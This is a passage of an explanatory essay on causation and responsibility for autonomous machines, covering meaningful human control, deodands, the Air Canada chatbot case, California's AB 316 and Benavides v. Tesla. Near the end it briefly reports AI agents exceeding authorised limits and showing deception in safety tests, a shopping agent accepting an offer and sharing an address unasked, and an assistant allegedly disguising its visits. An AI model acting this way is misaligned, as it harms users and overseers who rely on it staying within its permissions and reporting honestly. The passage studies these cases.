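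Fisher and colleagues point out that a car may break the speed limit because its information about the limit is wrong, or because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record the same thing in both cases. They think certifying an autonomous system may therefore require asking why it did something as well as what it did.

### A bookkeeper who does as she is told

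People can also be agents while doing exactly what somebody else says. Suppose a manager approves or rejects invoices, and a competent bookkeeper pays only the ones he approves. If she does this all year without exception, her record matches the throttle's, with A = C, and her actions carry 1 bit of information about the command. Nobody would conclude from this that she is an instrument like the throttle.

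She could have refused. Suppose the manager approves half of all invoices, and the bookkeeper would refuse to pay one in a hundred because it looked fraudulent. She has a veto, but her switch is almost always at 1. Her payments carry about 0.96 bits of information about the manager's decisions and only 0.01 bits about her own judgement. In a year when no invoice looks fraudulent, the figures are exactly 1 and 0, and someone with only the payment records couldn't tell that she was checking anything.

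But being able to refuse is not what makes the bookkeeper an agent either. The firm could replace her with software that pays an approved invoice only if the supplier is on a list. The software could also refuse payments, and its record of payments and refusals might be identical to hers.

Each of the three answers about where a machine's actions come from can explain the difference between the bookkeeper and the software, if there is one. Popa would say that the software checks suppliers only because the firm wants it to, while the bookkeeper has goals of her own, such as keeping her job and staying out of prison. List would ask whether we need beliefs and goals to explain what the software does, as we plainly do to explain what the bookkeeper does. Albantakis would examine how each is organised internally. None of them would count how often each obeyed. On Nyholm's account of supervised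 agency, a machine can defer to people all the time and still be an agent of a limited kind.

### Steering and naming a destination

Instructions usually leave some details unspecified. A manager, for example, tells a bookkeeper which invoices to pay but not which keys to press. With a car, one can calculate how much the instructions leave unspecified.

Suppose a journey passes through ten junctions, each with three exits. There are

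3¹⁰ = 59,049

possible routes, and choosing one of them takes log₂ 59,049, or 15.8 bits. A driver at the wheel supplies all of it. Now suppose that the routes lead to 1,000 destinations, with about 59 routes to each, and a passenger in a self-driving car names one. She supplies log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the machine settles the remaining 5.9.

A vaguer request leaves more for the machine to settle. If ten of the destinations are beaches and the passenger asks only for a beach, she supplies about 6.6 bits and the machine settles the other 9.2. If she names a town and asks to avoid the motorway, which rules out half the routes, she supplies 11 bits.

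The 5.9 bits measure what the passenger left open, not what the machine itself contributed. If the car always takes the shortest route, anyone with the map and the rule could have worked out the route as soon as she named the town, and the maker chose the rule. If the car also avoids traffic jams, other drivers helped determine the route. Bits are also a bad guide to importance, because they count each possibility equally. Whether to brake for a pedestrian is a single yes-or-no choice, but it may matter more than the choice among all 59,049 routes.

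Traffic psychologists have a related way of dividing a driver's work into three levels, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, take from John Michon. The top level is the plan for the journey, the middle level is manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the bottom level is movements of the wheel and pedals. A taxi passenger plans to reach a certain place at a certain time but decides nothing at the two lower levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think it would make control too easy to say that she controls the taxi just because planning is one of Michon's levels. People would then count as in control even when a machine carried out their general plans by processes that they neither understood nor directed.

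### Responding to pedals and responding to reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a stricter account. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people demanded such control without saying exactly what it was. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

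*Tracking* means that the system's behavior depends on the relevant reasons of the relevant people and on the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if either were different, the system would act differently. The idea draws on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are responsible for what they do. One of their examples is a man with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street who needs help. He could safely go out and agrees that he should, but his phobia makes it extremely hard to leave the house. His own mind keeps him indoors, but he isn't responding to what he accepts as a good reason to go.

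A car can fail in the same way while responding perfectly to its pedals. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator without noticing that a pedestrian has stepped out from behind a van. An ordinary car obeys and hits him. A car that refuses to accelerate disobeys her command, but she was trying to get home without killing anyone and would not have pressed the pedal if she had seen him. The car that refuses is therefore under better human control than the ordinary car, by the standard of tracking.

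The refusal has to depend on the right fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, a car that had learned to stop for the white stripes of a crossing would pass every test held at a crossing but would not stop for someone crossing elsewhere. The A320 at Warsaw had a similar fault, because its software checked for weight on both landing gear legs when it needed to check whether the aircraft had landed.

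Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the idea to the Tesla that hit a truck in May 2016 while on autopilot. The car would have slowed down if the driver had braked, so it was responsive to his pedals. He wanted to leave the driving to the car but also to arrive alive, and the car could not detect that these wishes had come into conflict. It failed to recognise the truck or that he was not ready to take over. A better system might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the machine respond better to what they have reason to want.

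Software can likewise follow a setting and still do something its user didn't expect. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that in September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had set the agent's permission to "Always", but thought it would still ask him before accepting an offer.

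### Whose reasons the machine tracks

The driver who failed to see the pedestrian would be glad that her car intervened. But if a driver wanted to run somebody over, a car that stopped him would no longer be tracking his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not count this as a loss of human control, because their condition requires only that the reasons belong to relevant human beings, who may be designers or lawmakers rather than the driver.

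Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a car that follows the driver's immediate intentions, such as turning the wheel, unless they conflict with something more general, such as getting home safely or obeying the law. In their example, John is driving home late and comes across a wreck. He wants to keep going, but the car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to get out and help. The car overrides both his control of the vehicle and his plan to go home, but it is tracking the legal requirement that drivers help accident victims. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not campaigning for such cars, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

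Countries may disagree too. Mirsky suggests that a self-driving car might exceed the speed limit for a passenger in a medical crisis. Fisher and colleagues noted that German law at the time of their paper did not allow this even to save a life, because it forbade endangering one person to save another. The car would track the passenger's reasons if it sped to hospital and the lawmakers' reasons if it kept to the limit. Engineers cannot measure how well the car is under control until somebody decides whose reasons count.

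The question of whose reason a machine acted on may not always have an answer. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds that the account conflicts with agent-neutral theories of reasons, on which some reasons don't belong to any particular person. On such a theory, the danger to a pedestrian is a reason for everyone to stop the car, so it makes little sense to ask whether the car stopped for the driver's reason or the lawmaker's.

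A machine can also be under control in this sense and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Her reasons are bad, but the weapon does what she wants, so it is under her control and she is to blame.

### Somebody who understands the machine

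*Tracing* requires that what a system does leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands the system's capabilities and possible effects and knows that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

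For a machine to be under meaningful human control, the same person must understand both its limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. Together they know everything they need to, but the weapon is not under meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see a similar risk with partly automated cars, if the manufacturer knows what the car cannot do and passes the responsibility to a driver who overestimates the car.

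Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Nyholm, hold people responsible if they knowingly leave an important matter to chance. So the coin-tossing device satisfies the tracing condition if someone knowingly installs it, although it tracks nobody's reasons. A device that does not obey its user could satisfy both tracing and tracking. An automatic train does not stop between stations when passengers shout at it to, but it can still respond to the reasons of the people who run the railway, and they may understand it very well.

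This doesn't settle whether the thing under control is an instrument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat autonomous systems as part of the mechanism by which people decide and act, which sounds like the view that machines are only instruments. But the bookkeeper is an agent, and she could meet both conditions too. She responds to the firm's reasons, even when she refuses to pay a fraudulent invoice that her manager has approved, and the people who run the firm may understand her work and accept responsibility for it.

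### When agents exceed their instructions

In 2026 several reports, including Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described AI agents that did more than people had authorised. These reports are good evidence that the agents were not fully responsive to the limits people had set, but they do not show where the unauthorised actions came from.

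According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies' own reports attribute much of the agents' behaviour to operational mistakes and to tasks that were too hard or impossible. If that is right, the people who set the tasks were among the causes that made a difference. The behaviour could also have come from training that rewarded success over staying within limits, or from a goal that an agent acquired without anyone intending it.

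Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by giving the same agent a solvable and an impossible version of a task, with the same limits on both. If it broke the limits only on the impossible version, the difference between the tasks would explain why its behavior changed. To explain why this agent broke the limits when another might have reported that it was stuck, the researchers would have to compare how the two agents were trained and what happens inside them.

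## Whom courts, lawmakers and ordinary people treat as the cause

Researchers can rerun a task to find out why an AI agent broke its limits, but a court usually has only one accident to examine and must still reach a verdict. English courts dealt with machines that killed people long before anyone suspected machines of having goals, and for centuries they had a legal procedure against the object that caused the death.

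### A penalty on a locomotive

A *deodand* (from the Latin for "to be given to God") was a thing that had caused someone's death. Its owner forfeited it to the Crown, which was supposed to put it to charitable use. In practice, a coroner's jury valued the thing and the owner paid that amount. According to the eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone, if a man climbed the wheel of a standing cart and fell to his death, only the wheel was forfeit. But if a moving cart ran over him, the whole cart and its load were forfeit, because their weight had made the wheel more dangerous.

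On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western Railway train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. Nine passengers travelling in open wagons died. The coroner's jury put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons.

Under the English law of deodand, a thing was forfeit if it had played a part in a death, even if the death had not originated with it. Blackstone wrote that if one man killed another with a third man's sword, the sword was forfeit, though everybody knew that the killer was the agent. A deodand on a locomotive therefore doesn't show that the law treated the locomotive as an agent. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes gave that interpretation some support in *The Common Law* (1881), where he traced such rules to a desire for revenge on the offending thing and noted how much weight the old cases gave to its being in motion. But by the 1840s juries also seem to have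 been using large deodands to express their opinion of railway companies, which is hard to explain as revenge on an engine.

In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand, a sum that the owner of an object that had caused a death had to pay to the Crown, even if he had done nothing wrong. In the same year it passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let the dead person's family claim compensation, but only from a person or company that had wrongfully caused the death.

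### When a later choice breaks the chain

To find somebody at fault, a court has to decide how far back to trace the causes of the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out a principle they found in both legal reasoning and ordinary speech. If someone's free, deliberate and informed act comes between an earlier act and the harm, and that person intends the harm, the later act is the cause and the earlier one is part of the background.

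In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken, which starts to burn. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. In both versions the forest would have survived without the cigarette, so under this principle a cause must be more than something the fire depended on.

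Courts have applied similar reasoning to deaths. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another adult had not caused the other man's death, because that man had freely chosen to inject it.

Suppose a garden robot pours the petrol. If its program treats smouldering bracken as rubbish to burn, the robot resembles the breeze, and a court would look to the man with the cigarette and to the robot's maker and owner. If pouring the petrol counted as the robot's own free and deliberate act, the chain of causation would end at the robot. A robot has no money and a court cannot usefully punish it, so whoever lost the forest would get no compensation.

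Hart and Honoré were writing about human acts. Johnson would say their principle can never apply to a computer, because a computer has no freedom. List's conditions make the answer less certain, since a machine that met all three would have a modest kind of free will. But List thinks responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, and a court could insist on that before relieving anyone else of responsibility.

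Even a free act does not always break the chain of causation. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because keeping thieves out was part of what he should have been doing. By the same reasoning, a company that says "the machine chose to do it" would need to show both that the choice was free and that preventing such choices wasn't the company's job.

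### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada came close to making this argument in a dispute over the price of a ticket. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could book a full-fare flight and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused his application because its rules required him to apply before the flight.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won in February 2024. According to a BBC report reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline said that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". But in the ruling, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada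 denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. He added that this argument "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it a remarkable submission. The phrase therefore looks like his description of what the airline's argument implied.

Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

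Moffatt didn't need a ruling that chatbots are only instruments, although this sounds like one. If an airport clerk had given him the same wrong advice, the airline would normally have been liable too, and a clerk is certainly an agent. The case is also weak authority on what chatbots are, since Air Canada did not explain why it believed it could escape liability and little money was at stake.

### California rules out a defence

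California lawmakers used Moffatt's case to argue for AB 316, a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. Its central clause bars these defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm (*California AB 316*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that no defendant had yet won with such an argument. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, calls the bill "largely preemptive". Companies sued over AI had relied on other defences, such as freedom of speech, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence.

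Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the aim but thought the clause was too broad. They worried that judges might use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even though it could bear on what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people were to blame. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove their case and defendants could still rebut it with evidence. In September 2025 the legislature wrote this into the bill. The final text allows any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the fault of any other person or company.

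The legislature's analysis illustrates the bill with an imaginary firm, XYZ Corp., which sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the firm skips some safety tests and never properly checks how its software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, which the software misinterprets, and the car accelerates and injures a pedestrian. XYZ may still argue that the car's manufacturer shares the blame because it fitted no manual override, and if a court agrees, XYZ pays a smaller share of the damages. It may not argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause that broke the causal chain. California has thus told its courts never to give a machine's choice the chain-breaking role that the stranger's petrol has in Hart and Honoré's example.

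Foreseeability is hard to separate from autonomy. Suppose a delivery robot leaves the pavement, crosses a lawn and knocks a gardener down. Its owner may show that the robot had made 50,000 deliveries without once leaving the pavement, and argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The owner may not argue that the robot did this by itself and that the owner is therefore not the cause, yet the same delivery log would support that argument too. The California Legislature adds to the difficulty by describing the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably" as one the bill is meant to rule out, although the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Judges will have to decide how to tell the two arguments apart.

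California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defense does not make companies pay for every harm their systems do. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a note for businesses, a company can still argue that it tested its system and took reasonable precautions. The note adds that the ban covers companies that bought their AI from someone else and know little about how it works.

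The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported AB 316, described AI systems as tools used by human beings and "not responsible actors". The bill's clause doesn't depend on this instrument view. Someone who thought that a trained machine was an agent could vote for the bill because injured people need somebody to sue. The committee expected cases in which nobody wanted what a system did and no design choice explained it. It wondered whether owners would then treat the machine as a kind of worker and argue that a rogue AI had gone beyond its duties, as employers sometimes argue about employees.

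### A foot on the accelerator

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court divides blame between a driver and a maker when nobody claims that the car acted for itself. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her.

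McGee was using Autopilot, which holds a speed and helps with steering but requires the driver to watch the road. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he had accelerated to 62 miles per hour where the limit was 45. In its request for the court to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said that pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control, so the car would not brake to hold its set speed. It said the system could not stop for stop signs in any case, and its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for one parked beyond the end of the road. Tesla also said that in the last 75 seconds the car sounded one alert and displayed four warnings, including one that the cruise control would not brake while McGee's foot was on the pedal.

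The car did exactly what McGee's foot commanded. Tesla based its defence on this, arguing that no other car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. But McGee would not have been pressing it if he had looked up, just as a driver would not keep going if he saw a pedestrian step out from behind a van.

The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have done more about drivers who don't watch the road. Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on roads with stop signs or cross traffic, but the car let McGee switch it on there. It judged his attention from the force of his hands on the wheel, without a camera. A driver who ignored enough warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car into park and then back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that trip, Marquette Law School reports. An expert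 for the plaintiffs testified that a longer wait after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla dismissed this as speculation and said it had tested the best cars of 2019 and found none that could have avoided the collision.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla put its share of the compensation at $42.3 million, which implies a total of just under $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, so Tesla's bill was about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

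Florida courts have two tests for a badly designed product: whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The first test made Tesla's advertising important. In a 2016 video mentioned in the court's pre-trial opinion, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". Tesla argued that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been talking about future cars, and that McGee had neither heard nor read his statements.

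In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business associations supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict punishes the company for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that braking for objects outside the lane would also have made cars brake for things that weren't there. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

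The punitive award may be the easiest part for Tesla to reduce. Tesla says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, or about $127 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, on evidence that Tesla considers essentially the same.

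### A person in charge who is not driving

British lawmakers have tried to settle in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of *user-in-charge*, a person who is in the car and able to take control but isn't driving. While an approved self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so in time. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

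McGee would not have had this immunity, and a British court would have treated him as the driver throughout. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if no person has to monitor it and be ready to intervene at once, and Autopilot required the driver to do both.

Parliament's 2024 scheme moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the seat to a company, not to the car. The company must answer to the regulator for how the vehicle behaves. Compensation is covered by a 2018 Act, under which the car's insurer pays anyone injured while an insured car is driving itself and may then recover the money from whoever was liable. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

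### Whose visit to the shop is it?

Even when a machine does what its user wants, people can dispute whether its actions count as the user's. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can go into a customer's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the company had carried on after being told to stop and had disguised the assistant's visits as those of an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant following a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user.

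In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant, Comet, out of customers' Amazon accounts. She found that Comet had likely entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon suspended her order while it considered the matter. Both rulings came before any trial.

Perplexity argues that the user acts through the machine, which is the simplest form of the instrument view. But a tool that shops for someone does not gain all of that person's rights. If a woman sends a friend to her club with her membership card to collect her coat, the club may still turn him away, even though he is acting for her. The same appeals court had reached a similar result in 2016, when it ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook with users' permission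 after Facebook had told it to stop.

The third party in the case was Perplexity, which designed the assistant and could change what it did, so Judge Chesney did not have to treat the assistant as an agent in its own right. The case involved a maker as well as a user, as does that of the driver whose car has a hidden speed limiter.

### Whom people blame

Jurors bring their own ideas about blame to such cases. To study these ideas, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked people to read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, 2020). Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was driving correctly, but the second took over and steered into the pedestrian. In others, the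 main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient about faults in automated cars, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

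The jury in *Benavides* also put most of the blame on the human driver. The verdict agrees with the experiment but does little to test it, because the jurors heard weeks of evidence about one crash, including how McGee drove and what Tesla knew, and the other party they blamed was a company, not a machine.

In two studies reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed a self-driving car more for its mistakes than they blamed a person driving an ordinary car, even in situations that would be harder for the self-driving car. Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation*, found that people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and thought the victim deserved more compensation.

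These findings can all be true, because Franklin and Liu, with their colleagues, compared separate crashes, while the 2020 experiment compared two drivers in the same car. People may judge a machine more severely when it is the only driver than when they can blame a person instead, even if the machine makes the same mistake. All three experiments used imaginary crashes, in which nobody had to pay.

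### Deciding who pays and finding the cause

A person can owe money for harm someone else caused. An employer pays when its van driver runs someone over while working, and nobody infers that the driver is a tool. A British insurer pays after a self-driving crash it had no part in. So a court making a company pay for what its machine did doesn't show that the machine was only a tool.

The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay keep these questions apart in a paper that Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises. They distinguish a machine's *status*, meaning whether it is a legal person with rights, from *attribution*, meaning how the law assigns intentions and responsibility for what it does. On their proposal, a court could treat a machine's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose without treating the machine as a person, much as courts attribute intentions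 to companies. They suggest five things to consider:

- how far the machine went beyond what anyone had told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing a goal in spite of obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- whether anybody can explain its behaviour
- where people were using it

The toy that goes around the furniture to block the lodger's door would do well on the second item in the list, but its owner or maker would still have to pay. Courts don't have to adopt the list, but it shows that someone can accept much of the functional view of agency and still hold a human being liable.

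Percentages of fault are also easy to mistake for measurements of causes. Suppose the plaintiffs' expert was right, and the crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, or if his car had kept Autopilot off after the strikeout. Then McGee's inattention and the car's failure to keep Autopilot off were both difference-making causes, and the percentages don't measure how much each contributed. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla by judging how badly each had behaved, and the figures add up to 100 because they were used to divide the compensation. If the jury had put 90% of the fault on McGee, Tesla's share would have fallen from $42.3 million to about $13 million, but the causes of the crash would have been the same.

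Lawmakers may also assign liability to prevent future accidents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Liability might well have that effect regardless of what caused a particular attack.

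The two inquiries are still connected, because a court normally makes a company pay only if the company's conduct helped cause the harm. If a reconstruction showed that McGee would have crashed even with Autopilot locked, the design of the lockout would be a poor reason to make Tesla pay damages. But a change in who must pay doesn't change what caused the crash, so if Florida passed a law making insurers pay for every such crash, an engineer reconstructing the one in Key Largo would have no reason to revise her report.
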